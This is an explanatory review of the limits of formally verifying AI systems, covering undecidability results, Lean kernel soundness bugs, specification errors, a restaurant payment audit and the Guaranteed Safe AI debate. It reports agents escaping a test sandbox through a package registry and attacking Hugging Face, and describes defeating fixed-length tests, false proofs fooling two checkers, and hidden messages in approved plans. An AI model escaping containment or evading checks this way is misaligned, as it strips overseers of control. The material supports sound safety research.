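Whether a program satisfies response, meaning that it answers every input, can depend on whether another program p halts. Given input n, one such program simulates p for n steps and answers unless p has halted by then, so it answers every input only if p never halts. Another simulates p to the end before answering any input, so it fails to respond only if p never halts.

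Pérez-Acle also proves that evidence can confirm compliance with any requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events guarantees compliance whatever the program does later. "Publishes a signed approval, with no payment before it" meets this condition, but "never pays without approval" does not, because a program that has done nothing so far could still pay without approval later.

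A rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook omits. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and overspends if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound rulebook cannot contain one, and the program searches forever without overspending. The program is longer than the rulebook's checker by a fixed amount, about 940 characters in tests with four simple checkers. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe and add it to the rulebook, but the enlarged rulebook omits another program of the same kind.

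### The cost of a time limit

If the requirements apply only to the first T steps (and, for response, to a fixed number of inputs), all three become decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps.

Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must, in the worst case, use roughly the whole time limit, up to a constant factor on standard models of a computer. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, then overspends if the answer is "safe" and stops if the answer is "unsafe". If the checker answers early enough for the program to do this within the time limit, the answer is wrong.

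Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Limiting a program to m bits of memory makes its safety decidable in principle, because the program then has at most 2ᵐ states. However, an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs, which is the worst case of state explosion. A checker that may return "don't know" can be much faster, and this worst-case bound doesn't limit average speed.

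### Lists that are good enough

A gatekeeper may not need to classify every program. Let O be the programs it must admit and P all the programs it is allowed to admit. It then needs only a set A with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper which always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting forever, a confirmable A is enough.

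For the spending agent, A could contain every program that can pay only by calling the verified guard. In a suitable programming language, a checker could establish from the code that a program meets this condition, even if nobody could predict what else the program would do. Pérez-Acle's practical examples include the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which admits only the extension programs it can prove safe, and proof-carrying code, where each program comes with its own proof.

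The theorem does not show that a useful list exists for any particular application, and simple lists can leave out many models that satisfy the property. In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle classified every deterministic model with three, four or five states. A list that admitted only models with no forbidden action anywhere included 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, the share included by a similar list fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. All these models are small enough to classify exactly, so the omissions are due to the crude lists, not undecidability.

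### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, to see how often ordinary programs cause trouble. About 1.6% were unsafe. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not taken the forbidden action by then.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs wrongly permitted |
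|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | 0% |

Most unsafe programs misbehave early, so a short test works well on typical randomly generated programs. The result is only weak evidence about code from a language model, because that code is not a random sequence of instructions. The error rates also exclude programs that the experiment could not determine to be safe or unsafe, and these may well be the hardest to test. Someone who knows the test's length can defeat it by making the program count past that point before it misbehaves.

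Longer confidentiality tests still rejected some compliant programs. The test compared what a program had published by the cutoff under each value of the secret. With cutoffs of 64 steps or more, it wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, all 5,434 wrongly rejected programs were publishing the same endless sequence under both values, but at different speeds. Comparing only the part that both runs had published would accept these programs, but it would also accept a program that publishes something for one secret and nothing for the other.

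A hard case can also arise without an attacker. One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open in November 2026. It passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

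### Better guesses and failed searches

Kang and Kim prove that a failed search for exploits remains inconclusive even if the search uses a language model that is much better at finding them than a fixed test. Their theorem concerns a loop in which a proposer suggests candidates and a checker tests each one until a candidate passes or the budget runs out. The candidates could be inputs that might break a program, or possible proofs of a theorem.

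Any answer the loop finds is correct, because the checker has tested it. But if the underlying problem is undecidable, the loop reports "none found" for infinitely many cases that do have an answer. If there were only finitely many such errors, someone could list them in a table, and consulting the table before running the loop would decide the undecidable problem.

This argument requires only that a computer can run the proposer and calculate the budget, so it applies both to a program that tries candidates in numerical order and to a model trained on every known exploit. The better proposer finds more answers within the same budget. Without a budget, a loop that eventually tries every candidate finds an answer whenever one exists, but runs forever when none does.

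Infinitely many cases can still be rare, and a failed search can be good evidence that a program has no exploit. Suppose that 10% of programs of some kind have an exploit, and that a search finds it in 90% of those programs. After a failed search, the chance that a program has an exploit falls to about 1.1%. This calculation assumes that the 90% success rate applies to the program being checked, and an attacker can try to make that assumption false.

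### Nayebi's theorems about corrigibility

Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The result concerns agents that an attacker may have rewritten, so that their original utilities no longer constrain them. Such an agent could simulate an arbitrary program and violate corrigibility once that program halts, so deciding whether it could commit a violation would require deciding whether the program halts.

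Nayebi extends the theorem to oracles in the computability sense, which answer questions that no program can. With an oracle for the halting problem, a checker could decide whether any ordinary program ever overspends. But if the agents can consult the same oracle, the checker cannot decide the halting problem for them. The same limit applies to stronger oracles if the agents can consult them too. Nayebi concludes that no oversight protocol of finite power can certify safety over unlimited time.

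That conclusion depends on giving the agents the same oracle as the checker. Pérez-Acle proves that for ordinary programs a halting oracle is enough to decide safety, but confidentiality and response need the next stronger oracle. Nobody can build either oracle, so the basic theorem is the relevant one for real agents.

The extension also contains a labelling error. For an oracle at level k, Nayebi assigns level $\Pi_{k+1}$ to the set of agents that can misbehave, but the proof establishes that level for the set of agents that cannot. The set of agents that can misbehave belongs at $\Sigma_{k+1}$. For agents without an oracle, this correction agrees with Pérez-Acle's result that evidence can confirm violations but not safety.

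Nayebi's positive result covers only the first H steps, where H is not too large compared with the description of the agent and its environment. An agent counts as safe if its probability of a violation in those steps is exactly 0. Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The algorithm simulates many runs, adds noise to protect privacy, and outputs "safe" if the average violation rate is below 1/4.

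This method cannot distinguish 0 from a small probability. An agent that commits a violation in 1% of runs would almost always pass. In the November 2025 version, the appendix guarantees only that the estimate is within 1/2 of the true probability, so a perfectly safe agent could get an estimate of 0.4 and fail. More samples would fix that error, but the proof would still need an unstated assumption that the true probability is either 0 or well above 1/4.

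Detecting a violation of probability p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs. If an agent flips 100 coins and misbehaves only when they all land heads, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ runs. A fast algorithm that decides whether any given agent's probability of misbehaving is zero is also unlikely to exist. Suppose an agent uses coin flips to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false, and misbehaves if the formula is true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast test for zero would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most complexity theorists doubt is possible.

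Sampling can still put an upper limit on the probability, but only for that environment and that number of steps, H. If the agent and environment are both deterministic, one run of H steps is enough to determine the outcome.

Nayebi also argues that the check can keep the agent's weights private. But in the proof, the verifier runs the simulations itself, so it must have a working copy of the agent.

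### Networks and transformers

A feed-forward neural network always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem does not arise, but verification can still take too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU neurons is NP-complete. Fixing which neurons output 0 makes the network linear and easy to check, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

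*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard-attention transformers that read a string of any length and accept or reject it. At each position, an attention layer selects the single highest-scoring position, taking the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. Attention in ordinary language models instead takes a weighted average over many positions.

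Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size. This is because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can check a count up to $2^{2^N}$, which has 309 digits when N = 10. The shortest string that a transformer accepts can have a similarly large number of symbols, so a transformer could reject every string that anyone could feasibly test and still accept a longer one.

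The result also holds when the transformer uses fixed-precision numbers, as real hardware does. But it does not directly cover a language model with a maximum input length, because such a model has a finite, though enormous, set of possible inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues build their hard cases deliberately, and a trained network may not resemble them.

### From worst cases to designed systems

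Some papers infer from such theorems that nobody can verify the alignment of an advanced AI system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. Using only systems that always halt and have finitely many possible inputs might avoid the problem, an idea Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025).

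Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. One finite configuration of a system can be checked in principle, but Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying safety across all finite configurations is undecidable. This is true of a procedure that must handle every sentence, but a designer needs to prove only one sentence about one design. Pnueli and colleagues' proof about a cache protocol, for example, covers any number of clients.

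The argument about self-modifying systems has a similar gap in reasoning. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always tell whether a property will survive the next change, and then concludes in a corollary that a property can be permanently certified only once the system has stopped changing what it computes.

A counterexample refutes the corollary. Let the property be "gives an answer on input 0", and let each modification replace a program that computes f(n) with one that computes f(n + 1). This modification meets the theorem's conditions because a program that never answers still never answers, and one that answers only on input 0 loses the property. But a program that starts with f(n) = n computes n + 1 after one modification, n + 2 after two, and so on. It never stops changing, yet induction proves that it always answers on input 0.

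Gumbau Mezquita grants that whether a particular system ever fails is an "empirical question" that no universal theorem can settle, but here a proof settles it without any experiment.

Großmann concludes more narrowly that the complexity results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions but, because they are worst-case results, do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Even for restricted systems, worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to difficulty in practice. Engineers routinely model-check temporal-logic properties, although the problem is PSPACE-complete and PSPACE is thought to be harder than NP. The best neural-network verifiers solve most competition problems even though the general problem is NP-complete.

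These successes depend on a suitable system and property. Engineers can design a guard or a kernel around an invariant, but ordinary training does not give a language model one. They can still prove properties of the software around the model, just as Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved properties of a kernel that runs unverified programs. If an attacker chooses the programs, hard cases may be common even if they are rare in random samples. A gatekeeper can then require a proof for each program, but it will reject some safe ones.

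## Wrong specifications, faulty checkers and mismatched code

A gatekeeper that runs only programs with safety proofs still relies on assumptions that the proofs do not cover. Kang and Kim name four conditions that must hold before a safety proof shows that a deployed system is safe, and the proof itself does not establish any of them.

| Condition | How it could fail for the spending guard |
|---|---|
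| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug makes the checker accept a "proof" that the guard testing only d ≤ 3 is safe |
| The theory is consistent | Someone adds the axiom "every byte is at most 252", which is false for 253 and makes every claim provable |
| The definitions say what people meant | The property limits the one-byte counter instead of the money paid out |
| The model matches the deployed system | The guard approves a request for 3, but the payment code reads the original text and pays 259 |

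These conditions describe the trusted base, which is everything the verification does not check but that must be right for the verified result to hold.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that every program is safe. Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory, a forerunner of those used in Lean and Rocq, turned out to be inconsistent, and he had to replace it.

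Kang and Kim show that a safety claim proved in a consistent theory is true. Suppose a theory proves that the guard testing only d ≤ 3 never overspends. Requests for 1 and then 3 overspend by taking the total to 4, and a proof in the theory can follow these two steps. The theory would then prove both the claim and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so consistency must always be partly taken on trust. But all the safety proofs in one theory rely on the same consistency assumption, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

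An added axiom is more likely to cause trouble than the logic itself. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking that the list contains no axioms other than the three standard ones.

### Errors in Lean's kernel

In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several errors that could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any other statement follows. The table summarises three sets of release notes in the Lean Language Reference: *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. Nanoda is a separately written checker for Lean proofs.

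| Version | Error | Found by | Did independent checking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Some definitions could contain undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, the recommended procedure was unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | The kernel skipped a type check inside some data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only with an up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
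| 4.34.0 | The kernel could mistake a malformed term for ordinary data | Selsam, with the same models | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 4.34.0 | A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, with the same models | Yes, checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The last three fixes first reached users in *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, and *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists several further kernel errors.

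The equality error arose from how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal. The test never wrongly returns "yes", but it sometimes misses an equality, so it could confirm a = b and b = c and still return "no" for a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so checking the first two equalities changed the result for the third to "yes". A crafted input used this change to make the kernel generate contradictory rules for a data type.

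None of these errors is likely to affect someone writing an honest proof. The 4.32.1 exploit needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, which could already get a bad proof accepted in simpler ways. The three errors in the 4.34.0 notes all required deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who accepts proofs from an untrusted source, and Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

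For such proofs, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly that statement. It can run both Lean's kernel and nanoda, so a false proof would have to pass two checkers written by different people in different languages.

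One false proof did get past both Lean's kernel and Nanoda. On July 25, Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, explains that the proof used two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel never inspected one part of the proof. Nanoda did, but a week-old version failed to check a type's name there, so it accepted an expression it should have rejected. A second checker makes accidental errors much less likely to go unnoticed, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and combine them.

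Checkers can also share bugs. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the checker *lean4lean* probably has some of the kernel's errors because its code derives from the kernel's. It did have the error behind the Collatz "disproof", but Lean's developers believe it lacks the malformed-term error, which the kernel and nanoda shared.

According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. AI systems helped find all five errors in the table, so the absence of reported bugs in Lean 3 may be partly because people had searched so little.

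A false proof can also pass without a kernel error. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual check marks beside an invalid proof of the theorem. The proof exploited a function for cutting up text whose compiled code behaved differently from its logical definition.

### Vacuous truth

Even a perfect checker will accept a true but useless statement. "If A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and a claim that holds only because its premise never occurs is called vacuously true.

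Suppose a company wants its spending guard to alert a supervisor whenever the language model requests 5 units. The programmer forgets to write the alert. In the formal model, the oracle returns only 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a request for 5 never occurs and the model checker confirms the property. If the real language model requests 5, nobody gets an alert.

One way to detect this is to have the model checker verify that the agent never requests 5. A counterexample would show that the premise can occur. Here, the checker confirms the claim, so the premise never occurs. Another way is to also check the property with its conclusion negated. If "the guard alerts a supervisor after every request for 5" and "the guard never alerts a supervisor after a request for 5" both hold, the agent never requests 5.

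*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool for the theorem prover Lean that tries to prove that a theorem's premises contradict each other. Its example is a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. Another check in the same set tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find cases where the premises hold but the conclusion fails.

A premise can also be possible to satisfy but so demanding that the theorem applies to almost no cases. Nayebi's condition for benefiting the human over several rounds is nearly that demanding.

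### Specifications written by language models

When a language model translates an English requirement into a formal one, the result may be valid code with the wrong meaning. If a user wants block A on top of block B, a translation that puts B on top of A will still pass a syntax check. A verifier would then accept plans that achieve the wrong goal.

In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying agents' plans, and cite results from the Planetarium benchmark. Planetarium tests translation from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a language for stating planning problems, by checking whether each translation is equivalent to a reference answer. Without examples or extra training, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% were semantically correct. For the best fine-tuned model, 34.2% were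 semantically correct.

These results cover only two systems on one task, so they don't give a range for language models in general. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do. The large gap between valid and correct translations is stronger evidence that a syntax check is not enough.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their review's nine main claims as "Very Low", the bottom grade, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They rate the other two as "Moderate". The review missed relevant work. When three of its authors screened the results of a repeated search, they all accepted 11 studies that were not among the original 38, and ten of these had been available at the time of the first search. They also all rejected three of the original 38 because those studies were about translating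 English into temporal logic in general, not about agents' plans.

### Code that differs from its model

The fourth condition failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through a package registry, which supplied software to the environment. The sandbox tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the sandbox safe, but Kang and Kim point out that even a valid proof about the tested model would not have prevented the escape.

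Proved code also runs on other software, which may have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent ran the library on about 106 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere.

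The first bug was in the Lean runtime, which allocates memory for all Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, this sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. This is the same error as in the byte counter, on a larger scale. The second bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte archive could crash the program.

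The theorem about decompression would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copy their input unchanged, so it does not show that compression makes files smaller. Proving that would take a separate theorem, which could not hold for every file because there are too few short files to represent all the longer ones.

### Model checking a restaurant's payments

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines the software that takes card payments at Dubray's restaurant. The cash register, the card terminal and the payment processor, Finix, have to agree on whether a customer has paid, even when messages between them are late or lost. Claude models wrote both the software and the formal models used to check it.

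The main check used TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA⁺. Before any fixes, each version of the model had between 43 and 103 states, and TLC explored all of them in under a second. With ordinary delays and lost messages, every invariant held. Dubray then enabled five further conditions one at a time, such as a failed database write or an early cancellation by staff. Each broke an invariant in 6 to 9 steps.

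The full audit found seven gaps. In the most serious one, a staff member cancels while the request for payment is still on its way to Finix. The cancellation has no effect because the request has not arrived yet. Once it arrives, the customer can still tap a card and be charged. The register shows the sale as cancelled and keeps no record that would help recover the money. Dubray reproduced this gap and two others by running the unmodified software with an emulator in place of Finix.

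A patch removed all the original counterexamples, but checking with all five conditions enabled together showed that the patched version could mark an order as paid after a partial payment. After a second patch, the invariants held in all 376 states of the enlarged model. Checking a separate model of crashes still revealed ways to lose track of a charge, which Dubray accepted as an operational risk. The checks covered only safety properties, not whether the software eventually resolves every uncertain payment.

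### Replaying recorded behaviour

Dubray also tested whether language models could write an accurate specification from about 3,000 lines of the payment code. Seven models each wrote five specifications in each of three formats, 105 in all:

- **Plain JavaScript.** A single function takes the current state and an action, and returns the next state.
- **SAM.** The specification is also in JavaScript, but has to use a library for SAM, a design pattern that Dubray created.
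- **TLA⁺.** The specification has to use a fixed set of variables and named actions.

The test replayed 101 recorded steps from 23 scenarios. Each recording contains the state before the step, the action and the state after it, described by seven fields such as the amount and the payment status. A specification passes a step if, given the recorded starting state and action, it produces exactly the recorded result. The table gives the average percentage of steps passed.

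| Language model | Plain JavaScript | SAM | TLA⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 88.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8 | 0 | 79.6 |
| Mistral Large | 97.0 | 79.6 | 34.5 |
| Devstral | 92.7 | 58.2 | 65.7 |
| Leanstral | 87.7 | 64.6 | 47.5 |

Plain JavaScript was best or tied for every model. Haiku scored 0 with SAM because it connected actions to the library incorrectly, so no action ever ran, although most of its logic was correct. The test's format caused many of the TLA⁺ losses. TLA⁺ specifications often leave out actions that are not allowed in a given state, but the replay required each such action to leave the state unchanged. When the steps the test could not score were excluded, the Claude models passed 97% to 100% in TLA⁺, but Mistral Large still passed only 59.1%.

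Dubray concludes that the structure of the format matters and the language does not. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it comes from one payment system and five attempts per format. The task was also easier than it would be for many programs, because the source code contained an explicit table of permitted transitions.

A perfect replay score means that a specification matches the software's recorded behaviour, including any bugs. This is evidence that the specification matches the code, but not that either does what people want. In two of the recorded scenarios, for example, the software charged $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked it as paid, and a specification had to reproduce those faulty steps to score 100%.

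Replay can miss errors in steps that nobody recorded. To test its sensitivity, Dubray removed one of two special rules from a correct specification. The altered specification failed on exactly the three recorded steps that depended on that rule, and it would have passed without those recordings. Replay is also useful after the code changes. The old specification failed on exactly six steps recorded from the patched software, all of which the patch had deliberately changed.

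A refinement proof, like the one for Moon and Varshney's containment layer, covers every step the code can take, whether or not it was recorded. Replaying a log with no request above 252 would miss the overflow in the one-byte spending guard, but attempting a refinement proof exposes it. The proof takes more work and still relies on the compiler and runtime to execute the code as formally described.

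Neither method checks assumptions about an outside service. When the register repeats a payment request, Finix replies with an error that identifies the existing payment. The software looked for the identifier in the wrong field, and the emulator put it there because it was written with the same misunderstanding of Finix. A single experiment with Finix's own test system revealed the mistake. The software could not recognise the real reply, so its procedure for recovering from duplicate requests never ran. Properties of that procedure covered real cases in the model but were vacuously true of the software when it was connected to Finix.

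## The dispute over guarantees about the physical world

Dubray found the mistake in the model of the payment processor with a single experiment. Models of weather, viruses or crowds are much harder to check, and researchers disagree about how much assurance a safety proof based on such a model provides.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems in safety-critical roles will need such proofs. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which takes three components to produce:

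- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a certificate, open to audit, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible.

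Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing insufficient because it relies on assumptions that may not hold in deployment. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for designing from theory, but weaker evidence for formal proof, which most bridge builders never used.

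### Caution and probability in a cold room

Suppose an AI system controls a cold room for vaccines, which must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Each hour it can cool the room by 1 degree, warm it by 1 degree or do nothing. Open doors, deliveries and the weather shift the temperature by a further amount w. The world model is

$$T' = T + u + w, \qquad u \in \{-1, 0, 1\}, \qquad |w| \le 0.5.$$

The model allows w to take any value in the range each hour, much as havoc allows any value of a type, and it assigns no probabilities to those values. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a deliberately cautious model a conservative overapproximation.

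A thermostat cools the room when T is above 5 °C and warms it otherwise. Induction shows that a room that starts between 2 and 8 °C always stays in that range. If the temperature is above 5 and at most 8, the next temperature is between 3.5 and 7.5. If it is from 2 to 5, the next is between 2.5 and 6.5. The proof still works if w can reach 1 degree in either direction. It fails for larger values of w because a room at 8 °C could then end up above 8 even with the cooling on.

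If larger shifts are possible but rare, a proof can give a probability bound instead. Suppose the chance of a shift of more than 1 degree is at most 1 in 100,000 in any hour. The room can leave its range only after such a shift, so adding up the chances for all 8,760 hours in a year gives at most an 8.8% risk that it leaves its range that year. This holds even if the hours with large shifts cluster together.

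The figure of 1 in 100,000 needs its own evidence. Supporting it with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 recorded hours without a large shift, the equivalent of recording 34 rooms for a year. Those hours must also be independent of one another and typical of future conditions.

When neither a proof nor a firm bound is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a risk estimate that provably approaches a correct bound as the computer does more work. This guarantee is weaker because the estimate may be too low at any moment, for instance if the calculation has not yet found a rare way the system could fail.

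### How accurate the model must be

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects mainly to the premises of proofs about the physical world. A proof applies to a simplified model, and nobody has anything close to a complete model of biology or society. Even with perfect rules, prediction requires detailed data about the starting state, which people often cannot collect. Dickson also argues that proofs about deployed machines cover only the software. Engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard program would run correctly, but none that the craft would land safely or that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

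*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model must be sound but need not be exact. A claim that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without specifying the exact temperature. The cold room example shows how such a model can handle missing data. The proof holds for any starting temperature between 2 and 8 °C, and with |w| ≤ 0.5 it also holds if the thermometer is off by up to 1.5 degrees.

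The reply is weaker for systems in which small differences grow. If uncertainty doubles at every step, a range of 0.01 degrees grows to more than 10 degrees after ten steps, and the model no longer rules anything out. *In response to critiques* accepts this limit and recommends the approach for well-understood domains not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

Soundness is also hard to establish. The cold-room model assumes that the cooler works, so it leaves out power cuts. It also contains only hourly temperatures, so the vaccines could overheat for twenty minutes between readings without violating the proved claim. Physicists know the laws of everyday matter very precisely, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole building from them. Engineers instead use approximations fitted to measurements, and a sound model needs a reliable limit on the error of each approximation.

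One example in the reply is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was useful, since the robot could beat most people, but nobody had shown it was sound by proving a limit on its error. A robot can win most of its games even if its model is sometimes badly wrong, but a safety guarantee has to cover those occasions too.

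The reply also proposes a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. This helps if the discrepancy shows up early and the cautious controller can still handle it. In a power cut, the monitor would detect the room warming, but switching to the backup thermostat would not help because the cooler would have no power.

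### Whether caution leaves a useful system

A designer could include power cuts by letting w reach 3 degrees. The model would then be sound for more situations, but no controller could meet the specification with 1 degree of cooling per hour, so the designer would have to add a generator or a stronger cooler. That expense may be reasonable for a cold room, and the failed proof would have revealed a real weakness.

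Biology is a harder case. Dickson doubts that anyone can build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, and argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level. *In response to critiques* proposes a more cautious test. A model would check how each protein that the virus codes for interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect a person.

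This test avoids simulating the body, but it would reject some helpful gene therapies, which must enter cells to work. The reply suggests storing antibodies against the dangerous proteins and refusing to synthesise only fragments that no antibody can neutralise. It concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The test also leaves out harms that do not involve infecting people, such as a crop disease, so its specification is narrower than "this DNA is safe".

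Some harms depend on systems outside the model. A program that sends ordinary web requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. Proving that it never does would require a model of every server it could reach. A more practical approach is to prove that no request can make the important servers break a stated rule.

A fallback can let a controlled machine operate cautiously with less loss of performance. In the "black-box simplex" design, an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler one could still take over safely. In the cold room, an AI controller might save electricity by leaving the cooling off. Before each action, a checker tests whether the next temperature would stay between 2 and 8 °C for every allowed value of w. At 7.3 °C the AI may leave the cooling off, since the room can reach at most 7.8 °C. At 7.6 °C the room could reach 8.1 °C, so the thermostat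 takes over. The design requires no proof about the AI's long-term plans, but it does need a safe state to return to, and there is none after a virus has been released or a secret published.

An approved plan could also carry a hidden message. To limit this, the reply proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so the reply also allows a looser limit. For example, an AI system that can choose among 1,024 equally acceptable delivery schedules can convey 10 bits through its choice.

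### Who checks the model

One of Kang and Kim's four conditions is that the world model is right, which a proof checker cannot verify. *In response to critiques* calls for world models that people can audit. Narrow AI systems would suggest edits and look for surprising consequences, but the reply opposes full automation because a mistaken or scheming AI system could then corrupt the premises of its own guarantee.

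Many AI systems already learn their own world models, but these are a poor substitute for the models that guarantees about the physical world need. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that they are designed to predict. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing the causal effect of reduced visibility or a degraded sensor on safety. The operating limits behind a safety claim also usually lie outside the learned model.

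Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a specified system, but the reply acknowledges that people must also trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

The two sides are closer on the form of the guarantee. Dickson would find it much more reasonable to seek "very rough estimates of tolerances or failure rates" than proofs of zero failures, and Dalrymple and colleagues' definition already allows probability bounds. They still disagree about whether anyone can justify the numbers that go into those bounds.

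### Whether narrow domains are enough

*In response to critiques* concedes that the approach has considerable limits. It does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or to work where safety depends on what particular individuals do. It recommends applying it to electrical grids, supply chains and research processes instead, and argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, especially for critical infrastructure.

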